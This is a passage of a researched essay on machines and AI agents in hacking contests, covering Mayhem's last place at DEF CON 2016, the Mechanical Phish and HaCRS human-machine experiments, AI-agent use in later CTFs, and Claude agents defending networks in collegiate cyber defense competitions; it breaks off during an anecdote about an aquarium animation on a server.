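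Human teams had a year's notice of the change, whereas players normally learned the rules of a DEF CON final about 24 hours in advance, according to Eyre. The 2015 qualifier had already included two DECREE challenges. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Quals Wrapup* (2016) reminded everyone of the change in May, and the full description of the format followed in June.

The 2016 qualifier gave teams practice for the final. Trail of Bits' *2000 cuts with Binary Ninja* (2016) reports that a third of the qualifier's challenges ran on DECREE. Some contained so many small programs that the post's author considered it effectively impossible to work through them by hand. Building a complete cyber reasoning system was unrealistic for most teams, so the author automated part of the work with an analysis tool, Binary Ninja. PPP went further and wrote its own analysis tools and a small fuzzer. Mayhem's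 opponents in the final therefore had some automation of their own, which made them harder to beat than people working entirely by hand.

The new format helped some human teams more than others. On CTFtime (2016), one player complained that the qualifier had too many tournament-style challenges and favored teams that had already been working on the format. Others missed the usual variety, though one called the new challenges "interesting but easy." PPP had a particular advantage because some of its members had helped build Mayhem and knew the format in detail.

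Public patches probably helped people more than they helped Mayhem, even though DARPA had developed the rule for machines. Mayhem had no tool for analyzing patches, while human players could read a patch, work out which flaw it fixed and exploit that flaw against teams that had not yet patched it. Price and colleagues found no case in the tournament of a machine exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had accidentally introduced.

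The choice of programs also favored people:

| | Machine tournament | DEF CON final |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 7 | 15 |
| Programs | 82 | a dozen or fewer |
| Difficulty, according to Tyler | easy to medium, perhaps slightly hard | all very hard |
| Length | just over nine hours | three days |

The tournament introduced a new program every seven minutes on average. No human team could have studied them all properly, but each machine had 1,280 processor cores and could work on many programs at once. DEF CON introduced a dozen programs over three days, about four a day, so a team could put its best people on each one for hours.

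The programs also differed. Price and colleagues described the tournament's programs as simple services, much smaller than most real ones. For a DEF CON final, Legitimate Business Syndicate wanted programs that were hard both to attack and to defend, ideally with several unrelated flaws. Larger and more complicated programs make path explosion worse, and a flaw that depends on understanding a program's purpose is hard to find by altering inputs. Mayhem's speed across many programs helped much less when there were only a few hard ones.

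Mayhem also had less chance to practice than before DARPA's tournament, when the machines could practice on DARPA's real system in sessions that Shoshitaishvili and colleagues put at about 30 minutes, or five rounds. The simulator the DEF CON organizers recommended accepted uploads but did not run them, so it could not show whether an attack worked. According to Tyler, the organizers had no real chance to test their separate system with Mayhem. The human teams were also new to that system, but they could work around its quirks as they found them.

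The format gave Mayhem a fair chance to take part, but the programs and the pace suited its opponents. In 2017, the organizers kept public patches but went back to scoring by flags. They also replaced DECREE with a processor they had designed themselves, which handled data in nine-bit units instead of the usual eight, and one team had to start by writing a converter to exchange data with it.

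## What Mayhem did against human teams, and why it finished last

Mayhem scored 72,047 points in the 2016 DEF CON final and came fifteenth out of fifteen. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016) published the final scores:

| Place | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 |
| 4 | HITCON | 93,539 |
| 5 | KaisHack GoN | 91,331 |
| 6 | LC↯BC | 84,412 |
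| 7 | Eat Sleep Pwn Repeat | 80,859 |
| 8 | binja | 80,812 |
| 9 | pasten | 78,518 |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 |
| 11 | 9447 | 77,722 |
| 12 | Dragon Sector | 75,320 |
| 13 | !SpamAndHex | 73,993 |
| 14 | 侍 (Samurai) | 73,368 |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 |

PPP scored about 58% more than Mayhem, but Samurai beat Mayhem by only 1,321 points. The runner-up, b1o0p, was a joint team from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities in China. One of its players, 宋, later assessed Mayhem's performance in *Rise of the Machines* (2016).

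### The rescoring

These are corrected scores. The referee was supposed to rerun each proof of vulnerability in every round after a team uploaded it, but during the event it did not, contrary to what the organizers had told some teams. The organizers admitted the error, reran the game without the error, and published the new totals.

The error had made working attacks less valuable. A team that uploaded an attack once and relied on the referee to repeat it would have earned points for one round instead of many, and its victim would have lost points for only that round.

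The correction did not change the winner. Tkacik had already announced PPP's victory on 8 August, the day after the contest ended. It is less certain whether any lower places changed, because the organizers' announcement and their results page, Legitimate Business Syndicate's *DEF CON Capture the Flag 2016* (2016), give only the corrected totals. But the organizers promised to release the game's database from both runs, and the results page links to a download of data from the final, so it should be possible to reconstruct the original order.

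Vamosi gives different totals in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, an episode of ForAllSecure's podcast. There, PPP has 133,000 points and Mayhem has 73,000, with the next team only 300 points ahead of Mayhem. Vamosi does not give a source. These may be the uncorrected scores, in which case Mayhem was last before the correction too. They may also be mistakes, since 133 is easily confused with 113. The official figures, which Brumley also printed in his own article, are safer to use.

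Rerunning the game could correct the scores but not the decisions teams had made during the event, when they saw fewer attacks than they should have. A team might have left a flaw unpatched because attacks on it seemed to have stopped, then lost points for that flaw in the rerun. This could have happened to any team, including Mayhem, which used crash reports to help decide when to patch.

### Ahead of some human teams

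The organizers wrote that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game, and Brumley said it did so on two of the three days. Alex Rebert, who led the Mayhem team, told Vamosi that Mayhem had been second or third to last during the main part of the contest, and called this "the main win".

Being ahead partway through is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the final used the tournament's scoring formula, Mayhem could have briefly overtaken a human team just because that team was offline installing a patch. The security writer Schneier notes in *AIs as Computer Hackers* that Mayhem was not last "in every category all of the time". But the published table has no categories, so it can't show whether Mayhem was better at attack or defense.

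Mayhem earned some of its points by hacking. Eyre, who played for PPP, remembered it scoring against human teams, which she had never seen a machine do in a contest.

### An exploit from one null byte

Mayhem's most impressive attack used a flaw that PPP's players had also found. The flaw let an attacker write a null byte (a byte of value zero) outside the reserved memory. Tyler, PPP's captain, told Vamosi that his team could use it to crash the program but thought turning the crash into a proof of vulnerability would be very annoying. According to Eyre, her teammate George Hotz was still trying to write an exploit when Mayhem began using one against PPP.

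The flaw looked unpromising because of the referee's test. According to 宋, an attacker had to name 20 bits it could control in the instruction pointer and in one other register. The referee then chose values for those bits, and the program had to crash with the chosen values in both places. A null byte is always zero, so an attacker can't use it to write the referee's values directly.

Mayhem's exploit first used the null byte to overwrite the lowest byte of an address stored in memory. Suppose the address is `0xBAAAAF48` and the program uses it to find variables it saved earlier. Replacing that byte with zero gives `0xBAAAAF00`, which is 72 bytes lower, so the program restores its variables from the wrong place. If that place contains data the attacker sent earlier, the attacker controls variables the program relies on, such as a length limit or another address. The attacker can then use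 the same flawed code again to write much more than a single zero.

To work this out by hand, a person has to track the contents of many bytes of memory at every step. Symbolic execution does that automatically. DECREE also made the task easier because, as 宋 notes, it did not randomize memory addresses, so the shift in the example would be 72 bytes every time the program ran.

In Brumley's more dramatic version, PPP could not figure out how to exploit the line of code, and Mayhem did so in a fraction of a second by reasoning about a program state that "would far exceed human understanding". Tyler's account doesn't support that last claim, since his team had judged the work too tedious and he could explain the finished exploit in a few sentences. Mayhem probably beat PPP here because it was faster at difficult bookkeeping, which is an advantage in a timed contest.

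### Patches that rivals copied

Human teams also used Mayhem's patches. Copying another team's patch is usually risky because it may contain a back door, but Tyler said that PPP took Mayhem's patch many times when it looked good, because the players knew Mayhem would not have added one. PPP also saw other teams do the same.

PPP had good reason to be confident, since Tyler and his teammate Ned had both worked on Mayhem, but the other teams were guessing. A machine will install a back door if its builders program it to, as ForAllSecure had once planned for DARPA's tournament.

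Checking a patch was difficult. *The Cyber Grand Challenge* (Musca, 2016) lists recompilation among Mayhem's patching methods. A recompiler takes a compiled program apart and builds a new version, so the result can look very different even if the repair is small. In the notes on Mayhem, 宋 wrote that all the executables had been through a recompiler and admitted being unable to reverse-engineer them. A b1o0p player was working on a tool to compare patched programs with the originals, but it would be less useful when much of the program had changed.

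The copying is good evidence that strong players respected at least some of Mayhem's patches. It may also have hurt Mayhem's ranking. A rival that copied a patch got the protection without having to write it, and Mayhem got no points for having written it. Mayhem could not copy its rivals' patches because it had no tool for analyzing them.

### Very hard programs

Tyler's first explanation for Mayhem's last-place finish was that the contest was hard. 宋 said that the final had eight programs and that a single program often hid several flaws, so 宋 doubted a claim that Mayhem had solved seven of the eight. A machine that finds one flaw may miss others that rivals can still use to break in.

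In the machine tournament, the seven machines together broke into 20 of the 82 programs, or about a quarter, and most of those programs were easier than DEF CON's. At that rate, all seven would have broken into about two of DEF CON's eight programs. Mayhem was playing alone, so it could be expected to break into fewer.

Ned said that Mayhem solved some of the problems but had trouble exploiting them. He told Vamosi, in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, that he had worked on the code that turned Mayhem's findings into usable exploits. In his view, finding an input that triggers a flaw is the more stable part of the work, and exploitation gets messier the closer an attacker comes to a finished attack. The attacker may have to combine the flaw with known techniques or a second flaw, and people have to program those combinations into the machine.

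The difficulty of the programs can explain why Mayhem finished so far behind PPP, and it would have mattered even if everything else had worked. It explains less well why Mayhem finished behind Samurai, because the human teams had to attack the same programs and some of them may not have got very far either.

### An untested referee

Tyler also blamed the separately written referee software, which nobody had properly tested with Mayhem. He said its differences from DARPA's version caused problems, and Ned remembered "tiny misconfigurations".

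Neither of them gave a full list of the errors. One known error is the failure to repeat proofs of vulnerability, which the organizers corrected for in the final scores. Another is the faulty traffic data, which they could not correct for afterwards because it had affected what Mayhem did.

Much of the connection clearly worked, because Mayhem's attacks scored points and rivals could download its patches, which must therefore have reached the referee. Smaller incompatibilities may still have lowered its score. For example, if the new referee measured a patch's speed differently, Mayhem could have chosen the wrong patch. But without evidence of rejected or misjudged submissions, this possibility can't explain much of the gap.

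### The reversed traffic

The traffic data is a better explanation. The records that teams received had the sender and receiver reversed. In Tyler's example, if PPP attacked Mayhem, the record listed Mayhem as the attacker and PPP as the target.

PPP's players realized that this was wrong and swapped the two, but Mayhem couldn't do the same because it had no way to check the game's data for errors.

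Traffic is valuable in this kind of contest. Tyler said that it gives a team an important first idea of what a harder program does, and Rebert said that teams get many of their exploits by studying the attacks that others send. 宋 lists tools that b1o0p's players made for searching the traffic, replaying it and detecting proofs of vulnerability in it.

Ordinary messages can also help a fuzzer. In the earlier `greet` example, a legitimate user's message would already contain the number 333,331, so a fuzzer that started from that message would pass the arithmetic test immediately. If Mayhem relied on the reversed labels, it would have treated the program's replies as input and missed the user's message.

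Mayhem could still find flaws, build attacks and write patches despite the fault, because fuzzing and symbolic execution can work from the program alone. But it lost the chance to learn from stronger teams' attacks, which was the easiest way for a weaker attacker to keep up. That could have been a serious loss, with fourteen human teams attacking very hard programs.

### The overnight repair

The contest rules were looser than DARPA's, and the organizers allowed some people to work on the Mayhem team. Rebert said they mostly just sat there and made sure Mayhem ran smoothly. But he spent much of one night changing Mayhem so it could read the traffic correctly. It then analyzed all the traffic and found a few more crashes, which he considered "pretty significant". He didn't say whether any of those crashes led to a successful attack.

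It is also unclear how much of the contest was left when Rebert made the repair. 宋 wrote that the traffic was faulty for the first two days. According to CTFtime, the contest ran from 11 a.m. on Friday to 2 p.m. on Sunday, Las Vegas time. If Rebert made the repair on the second night, Mayhem had correct data for only the last few hours. If he made it on the first night, Mayhem had correct data for more than half the contest, and the fault explains much less of its last-place finish.

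Brumley claimed that Mayhem was beating some teams on two of the three days, but he did not say which days. If they were the first two, Mayhem was ahead of some human teams while its traffic data was faulty and fell to last place afterward. This would be evidence that the faulty data was not the main problem, although the human teams may also have improved as they got to know the programs.

Because of the repair, Mayhem was only partly autonomous at DEF CON. The organizers congratulated it as the first autonomous computer system to play in the contest, and it did find flaws, write exploits and choose patches by itself. But Rebert diagnosed its most serious known problem and rewrote part of its code during the game. DARPA's rules for the machine tournament would not have allowed this repair, and DARPA had refused even to let the team reboot Mayhem when it stopped submitting.

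### A gap in skill or a faulty connection?

There is a strong case that Mayhem lost because it was less skilled. Mike Walker of DARPA predicted last place before the game began and before anyone knew about the traffic fault, because the contest was "played by masters" on their home turf. PPP also received reversed traffic, and its players coped with it at once. Dealing with unfamiliar or misleading data is part of hacking, and real defenders often work with incomplete logs and badly documented systems. A machine that needs a programmer to tell it that two labels are reversed lacks an ability that also matters outside the contest. Even with perfect data, Mayhem would have had only a fixed set of techniques to use on very hard programs, while people could invent new ones.

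Brumley interpreted the result in much the same way, writing that humans are better at abstraction, intuition and creativity, and machines at precision, brute force and scale. By intuition he meant noticing that some part of the code looks tricky and concentrating on it. His article doesn't mention the traffic fault, and neither does Musca's account of the match, which concludes that human experts still outperformed the machines.

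The case for blaming the connection is also strong. ForAllSecure had built Mayhem to a written specification, and the organizers had promised to use the same interface. They reversed the labels by mistake, and one programmer fixed the problem in a night. Programmers on the human teams could rewrite their own tools whenever something went wrong, while Mayhem's tools stayed as they were until somebody on its team intervened. The contest was therefore partly a test of whether a competitor could repair its own software.

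Mayhem also stayed close to the human teams despite the fault. 宋 wrote that the DEF CON platform did not match DARPA's and that it was a pity there had been no fair contest. 宋's team finished almost 27,000 points ahead of Mayhem and had no obvious reason to make excuses for it.

Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the table. The reversed traffic could easily explain the 1,321 points between Mayhem and Samurai. Under the tournament's formula, Mayhem would have closed that gap by keeping rivals out of one program for another fourteen rounds. The fault is much less likely to explain the 41,508 points between Mayhem and PPP, and none of Mayhem's builders claimed that it did. Mayhem was almost certainly much weaker than the best human teams, but it may not have been weaker than the worst human team in this final.

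### The builders' disagreement

The people who worked on Mayhem disagreed about what had happened. Tyler blamed both the hard programs and the problems with the referee. Ned thought the contest had never clearly shown what Mayhem could do on equal terms, and said he still did not know. Rebert called the comparison "not an entirely fair" one because of the technical issues, but added that it may have been fair, since machines are not very flexible.

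Mayhem's builders also had an interest in how people saw the result. ForAllSecure sold products based on Mayhem, and its podcast episode includes an advertisement for them. The traffic fault and the null byte story both make the company's technology look better than last place does. But a strong performance by the humans was also good for some of the builders. Brumley was PPP's faculty mentor as well as the head of ForAllSecure, and Tyler and Ned were on the winning team.

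This makes some of their statements more credible than others. They called Mayhem "competitive," as a company would be expected to say of its product. Rebert's admission that his machine could not handle a simple error, and that he had to step in and fix it, is more convincing because it did not help the company. 宋 independently reported that the traffic was faulty, so there is little doubt that the fault occurred. How many points Mayhem lost because of it is still unknown. The organizers' second run can't settle this because it reused what Mayhem had submitted during the contest, and Mayhem might have submitted different attacks and patches if its data had been correct from the start.

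## Machines playing inside human teams

Mayhem competed in the 2016 DEF CON final, and the Santa Barbara group Shellphish also brought a machine. Shellphish, whose Mechanical Phish had come third in DARPA's tournament, was the only team to qualify for both events, so it played as a hybrid, with people and a machine working on the same programs. It finished tenth of fifteen.

### What Mechanical Phish contributed

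Like Mayhem, Mechanical Phish combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues wrote that a dozen people built it in just over three months. It was the best attacker in the machine tournament, exploiting 15 programs while no rival exploited more than 11. Its builders attributed its loss to patching. A few hours before the start, they set it to install every patch that ran fast enough, as soon as it was ready. They later calculated that it would have scored 271,506 points, enough to beat Mayhem, if it had patched only the programs it could exploit.

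At DEF CON, unlike in DARPA's tournament, Mechanical Phish could use what Shellphish's players typed into a program as seeds, the starting inputs that a fuzzer alters. Without help, Mechanical Phish started on every program with the single word "fuzz". If the program plays chess, random changes to that word will almost never produce a legal game, so the fuzzer is very unlikely to reach a flaw in the endgame code. A person who plays one game to the end gives the fuzzer an input that already reaches that code.

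Shoshitaishvili and colleagues reported that Mechanical Phish found more than half of the combined team's vulnerabilities after building on human input. The machine's share of Shellphish's points may have been different, because a vulnerability scores only once a team has a working attack, and some are worth far more than others. Some of the flaws the machine found were ones the players would presumably have found a little later, and others were so deep in a program that it could not have reached them without the players. Shellphish finished about 6,000 points ahead of Mayhem, but nobody knows where its players would have finished without the machine.

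### A machine that asks for help

Usually, a human expert runs the analysis and uses tools to help. The team reversed these roles in a follow-up experiment, described in *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017). In their Human-assisted Cyber Reasoning System (HaCRS), a modified Mechanical Phish ran the analysis and requested human help with finding new inputs.

HaCRS sent people small jobs called tasklets. Each worker saw a short description of a program, a log of earlier sessions with it and a terminal. The goal was to make the program run code that no earlier input had reached, and a score showed the worker's progress. HaCRS also searched the compiled program for messages it could print but had not yet printed, and listed them as targets. In a game of rock-paper-scissors, a target might be "YOU WIN!!!", which workers could try to reach without understanding program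 analysis. The fuzzer then altered the workers' inputs.

Just over 300 workers took part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, at a cost of about $2,000 across all the experiments. Five computer science students, who could program but had no training in program analysis, worked on 23 of the programs. The researchers compared six arrangements on the same 85 programs, each of which had at least one flaw:

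| Source of the inputs | Programs crashed | Median share of code reached |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 0 | 47% |
| Workers and students | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzer | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53% |

On their own, people reached more code than the fuzzer but crashed almost nothing. They used the programs sensibly, which rarely causes a crash. One program was a calculator that showed only a prompt, without instructions. The workers figured out what it was and typed in well-formed equations. The fuzzer then added a symbol they had missed to one of these equations, and the calculator crashed. An hour of fuzzing from machine-made seeds found no crashes.

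People helped most when a program had a purpose they recognized. One program took pizza orders, and the customer had to choose the crust, then the cheese, then the toppings. Workers reached 52% of its code, while the automatic methods reached 19%. People were much less useful on six programs that required technical knowledge and did nothing an ordinary person would recognize. The fuzzer crashed one of the six with or without human help, and adding symbolic execution raised the total to three.

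Adding people to the standard Mechanical Phish raised the number of crashes from 36 to 56. The researchers chose these 85 programs from a set of 250 because people could use them by typing text, so the gain would probably be smaller on most software. The study did not test whether untrained workers could help turn a crash into an attack. Still, it tested every arrangement on the same programs, so its result is much better evidence than Shellphish's tenth place of what people and machines add to each other.

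### DEF CON after 2016

The 2020 final included a robot-hacking challenge called "rhg", one of four challenges that Order of the Overflow (2020) streamed live. Shellphish came seventh of sixteen that year.

The organizers also limited how much a team could gain from automation in the rest of the game. Order of the Overflow thought that letting teams reuse rivals' recorded attacks had often rewarded automatic copying over human analysis. In its first two finals, it withheld the traffic records until a program was nearly out of play. In 2020, it gave attackers a second entrance to each program. Victims couldn't see traffic through this entrance, but a flag stolen that way was worth only half a point. Almost all attacks in the first half of the contest used the hidden entrance, which left systems that copied attacks with little traffic to work from.

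A\*0\*E won the final, beating PPP by 970 points to 968. A tool that earned its team three extra points could have decided the title, and nobody could have seen its effect from the ranking.

DEF CON added a one-on-one tournament, LiveCTF, in 2022. Each team sends one player per match, and both players race to solve the same puzzle on a live stream. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), written by a player on a rival team, describes how Blue Water won LiveCTF in 2025 with help from an AI agent. At the start of each match, Blue Water's player launched the agent and then tried to solve the puzzle by hand. In one match, the agent solved the puzzle and submitted the flag, but the player kept working on the puzzle, and the commentators and the team took a while to notice that the agent had finished.

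SRLabs says the agent solved three of the five matches by itself, while another player at the final put the number at two. The setup seems to have been about ten parallel agents based on Devin, a commercial AI system for writing software. Some players felt this was close to cheating, but the rules allowed it.

LiveCTF suited the agents well because its designers wanted puzzles that a top player could solve in under an hour or so, and players could tell immediately from the flag whether their answer was right. The tournament was meant to be one-on-one, but Blue Water's opponents faced one player and perhaps ten agents.

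A language model also solved a challenge called "ico" in the main 2025 final. A player reported that it needed very little human input, after skilled teammates had spent about four hours on the same challenge. How much credit the model deserves depends on what it started with. People who study a program for four hours usually leave notes, names for its functions and a list of failed ideas, all of which would help the next attempt. Someone also had to decide that this challenge was worth giving to the model.

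Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that teams solved two of that final's challenges with major help from language models, which weren't particularly useful for the others. A challenge is worth more when fewer teams solve it, so the ones that models could not do still decided the winner.

The same article describes what the person does in such a team. At BSidesSF 2026, an easier fixed-puzzle contest, its author set up a virtual machine with hacking tools, including Ghidra, which translates compiled code into a more readable form. A short script downloaded each challenge into its own folder. The author started a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in each folder with a one-line instruction to solve the challenge and keep track of progress. The author then moved between windows, occasionally suggested a better direction, and worked by hand on the puzzles that looked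 interesting. Almost all of the human work was preparation and supervision, which the scoreboard did not record separately.

### The August 2026 final

Blue Water won the main DEF CON final in August 2026 with 578,103 points, 27% more than the runner-up, after coming second in each of the previous three years. According to Georgia Tech, the team that had won the last four finals did not compete in 2026 because it was running the contest. DEF CON (2026) had chosen it as the new organizer, under the name Benevolent Bureau of Birds. That team's absence is a simpler explanation for Blue Water's move from second to first than an improvement in Blue Water's agents.

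Georgia Tech's account of the victory does not mention AI, so it does not show what the rules on AI were, whether any autonomous team competed, or whether Blue Water used agents again. Given what Blue Water had done in 2025, it would be surprising if its players had stopped using them.

It does describe some ordinary automation. A new rule let teams win back part of the points for a stolen flag if they could find that flag in their recorded traffic. Kevin Stevens, a doctoral student on the team, built and maintained a service to do this. The service presumably earned points while Stevens worked on other things, but nobody would call it a member of the team. Human teams at DEF CON have always brought programs like this, so there is no clear line between a team with good tools and a hybrid team.

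Team size also varies. SRLabs describes 30 or more people playing together on one team. In the May 2026 qualifier, a joint Brazilian team had about 73 participants, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026). If a team of 30 with agents finishes just ahead of a team of 70 without them, the ranking doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

Autonomous agents had their own contest at the same conference. In AI Village's *HalCTF*, people built agents beforehand that then had to attack the challenges on their own. The agents used a central model service run for the contest, so a team could not win just by paying for a better model. The rankings should therefore depend more on how well people designed their agents.

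### Agents among the top teams

Hack The Box, the company behind the practice platform, let teams register separate accounts for AI agents in its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a large fixed-puzzle contest. According to company figures reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026), 54 teams registered 93 such accounts, of which 46 were active.

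Agents were much more common near the top:

| Final position | Teams with an agent account | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 17 of 25 | 68% |
| 26 to 100 | 16 of 75 | 21% |
| Below 100 | 21 | small |

The agents themselves made up 2.7% of the accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags, which earned 4.6% of the points. These figures may be too low, because a player could use a language model from an ordinary account or submit a flag that an agent had found.

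The pattern at the top has at least two explanations. Agents may have lifted teams into the top 25, or teams that were already good may have adopted agents sooner. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the company's researchers as writing that the findings don't establish that AI made the teams better. The company's chief executive nevertheless concluded that human skill is becoming more important. That may be true, but these data don't show it, and Hack The Box earns money from people who want to practice hacking.

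The median solve also came sooner, falling from 26 hours after the start in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026, and the number of teams that solved every challenge rose from two to fifteen. AI is an obvious possible cause, but the challenges and the teams also changed, and Hack The Box could not separate the effects.

In November 2025, the company had run a more direct comparison, called NeuroGrid, in which teams with and without AI worked on the same 36 challenges. The teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of those without it, though this advantage fell to 1.69 times among the top 5%. The only team to solve all 36 challenges was human-only, and the best team with AI solved 32.

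The last result is weaker evidence than it seems. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports 958 human-only teams and 120 with AI. With eight times as many teams, the human-only group was much more likely to include an exceptionally good team, even if AI helped every team that used it. The figure for the top 5% has a similar weakness. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, it compared about 48 human-only teams with six that used AI.

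The overall advantage of 3.2 times probably overstates what AI adds. Teams chose whether to use it, and people who prepare an agent for a contest are likely to be more committed than people who sign up out of curiosity. Shapira also reports that some of the weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower, and that such teams could lose time by following an agent into a dead end.

### Who gets the credit?

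A hybrid team's placement depends on the skill of its people, the quality of its system and how well they work together. A team of mediocre players with a strong system may therefore finish in the same place as a team of strong players with a poor system.

A solo player who came fifth at BSidesSF in 2025 estimated in the Include Security article that the same person would have come about 75th in 2026 without a language model. The drop would presumably come from stronger competition, since so many rivals now had agents, and not from a decline in the player's skill. Although this is only an estimate, it illustrates why placements are hard to compare across years.

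Some organizers have tried to separate people from machines with rules. UMassCTF (2026) ran the same challenges on the same infrastructure for two divisions, a regular one and an "Old Fashioned" one for players who preferred the traditional human contest. The shared setup makes the scores comparable, but different people choose each division, so the comparison has the same weakness as NeuroGrid.

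The rules are also hard to enforce. *ritsec 2026* (sylvie, 2026) describes a trap for teams that broke the AI rules of the RITSEC contest. A few challenges would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a language model almost no time. Teams had to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so they couldn't explain a suspiciously fast answer by claiming they had held it back. If a team was too fast, the organizers looked at its other answers and asked for written explanations.

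A better design would have the same players compete with and without their system. They can't solve the same puzzle twice, so the organizers would need two sets of new challenges, A and B, of similar difficulty. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would use their system on set A and work without it on set B, and the other half would do the opposite. Each team is then compared with itself, so a team's skill isn't mistaken for a benefit from its system. If one set is easier, it helps both conditions equally. Half of each group should also start with the system and half without it, in case players get tired or improve with practice. The organizers would also run each system alone on both sets.

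The HaCRS experiment came close to this, using programs instead of contests. People and machine together crashed 56 programs. The machine alone crashed 36, a loss of 20, and the people alone crashed one, a loss of 55. The two losses add up to 75, more than the total of 56, because at least 19 of the crashes needed both. So even a perfect experiment can't determine what percentage of the result belongs to the machine. It can measure how much worse a team would do without its system, or without some of its people, which is more practical to know.

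Fixed-puzzle contests suit this design because the challenges don't react to the players. An attack-defense final is harder to test because a team that loses its system also becomes an easier target, so its rivals gain points and change their plans. To measure Mechanical Phish's effect on Shellphish's result, the organizers would have had to run the final at least twice, against the same fourteen opponents but with different programs. They would probably have needed several more runs to distinguish the machine's contribution from luck.

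## Claude as a defending team in collegiate contests

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, began entering teams in the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) against teams of students. Unlike hybrid teams, which have people who can step in when the machine goes wrong, Anthropic's teams had no human players. Claude agents had to run a company network for eight hours or more while people attacked it.

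A collegiate team's score combines running services, completed injects and deductions for break-ins. Suppose a team's services pass 80% of their checks, its injects earn 60% of the available points, and it loses 20% to break-ins. Under NECCDL's weights, it scores 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 points out of 100. A service that fails a check earns nothing for that interval, and a late inject earns nothing. A very poor incident report can lose a team points instead of winning some back, so a team doesn't gain by submitting everything it can write. NCCDC's national rules also deduct points from teams that use the organizers' recovery services.

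### The results

| Date | Contest | Length | Claude's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2025 | Western regional qualifier | 8 hours | 10th of 28 |
| March 2025 | Western regional | 16 hours over two days | 6th of 9 |
| 27–28 March 2026 | Western regional | two days | 5th of 9 |
| 24–25 April 2026 | National final | two days | 7th of 11 |

Anthropic published the 2025 results itself. It called the qualifier a preliminary experiment and the regional a more competitive event.

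Qweary (2026) reports in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* that Anthropic entered two teams of agents in the 2026 qualifier and one in the regional. This blog post is the main source for what happened at the regional. Qweary volunteered on the red team and saw the exchanges between attackers and agents first-hand, but did not grade the injects. Qweary had also built an AI tool that some of the attackers used, and so had a reason to welcome the defenders' mistakes. Anthropic had entered an all-AI blue team in the same region a year earlier, although the post describes the 2026 team as probably the first in a live sanctioned contest.

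The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, is the source for the agents' seventh place in the national final. This can't be an official placement, because NCCDC requires competitors to be full-time students and leaves exhibition teams out of the rankings. Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) accordingly counts ten teams and doesn't mention the agents. Western Washington University's *WWU Cyber Defense Team claims third place at national cybersecurity competition* (2026) gives the same top three: Dakota State, the University of Virginia and Western Washington. UT San Antonio (2026) reported sixth place for its students. The agents' score would therefore have put them just below San Antonio's team.

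Anthropic arranged for the agents to play in the final, although they had not qualified. They had finished fifth in the Western regional, where only the winner qualified directly and the runner-up got a second chance in a wildcard round.

It is uncertain which models played. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) names Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the most advanced model available during the spring 2025 contests. Anthropic released that model on 24 February 2025, so it presumably used an earlier one in the qualifier. At the 2026 regional, the agents signed a letter "Claude (Anthropic Opus)", but Opus has several versions, and a model can be wrong about which one it is. The New York Times did not name the model used in the national final. Its article mentions Claude Mythos, a newer model that Anthropic was limiting to a few trusted organizations, but doesn't connect it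 with the team.

### Roles, terminals and summaries

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude specialized roles, which it called personas. One was network hardening, such as closing unneeded connections and replacing weak passwords. Another was incident response, which means finding out what an intruder has done and undoing it. Anthropic credited these roles with keeping Claude's services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services.

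The later teams used many agents. According to Qweary, two Anthropic research fellows fielded 30 to 40 at the 2026 regional, and the team in the national final had up to 32. Having many agents helps in this kind of contest because the work comes in many separate pieces. The organizers of the 2026 regional had nearly doubled the number of scored services since that season's earlier practice events, and a team of six or eight students can't watch them all at once. But parallel agents also have to keep track of one another. If one agent changes a password without recording it, another may be locked out and mistake this for an attack.

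In 2025, the agents worked only through a terminal, a text window for typing commands and reading their output. At the qualifier, Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool that ran its commands, which hurt its performance. For the regional, they provided a sturdier tool that showed Claude something closer to what a person would see on the screen. Anthropic reported that the new tool helped Claude manage a network of many computers with different operating systems.

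The hardest part was the length of the contest. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's instructions, the commands it has typed and all the output it has received must fit in that window, and sixteen hours of running a network produce far more text than it can hold. Anthropic therefore told Claude to write a summary of its status and progress to a file whenever it neared the limit, so that a fresh instance of Claude could carry on from there.

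Suppose an agent has changed the passwords on twelve servers, found a suspicious account on one of them and taken a web server offline for repairs. Its successor needs to know the new passwords, the name of the account and that the web server is still offline. If the summary leaves out the web server, the successor has no reason to finish the repair, and the service earns no points until an agent happens to check it.

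These losses compound because each summary builds on the one before. If every summary keeps 90% of the important facts, only about 35% remain after ten handovers. An agent can recover some of the lost facts by rereading logs and settings on the network, if its summary still includes where to find them. Anthropic found that the method generally worked well, but it failed badly at least twice.

### The aquarium

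At the 2025 regional, Claude never managed to log on to one of its servers. Whenever anyone connected, the server played an aquarium animation drawn in text characters. Keane Lucas, the Anthropic researcher who entered Claude in the contests, told Axios that a person can stop such an animation by pressing Control+C, the usual way to interrupt a program in a terminal.

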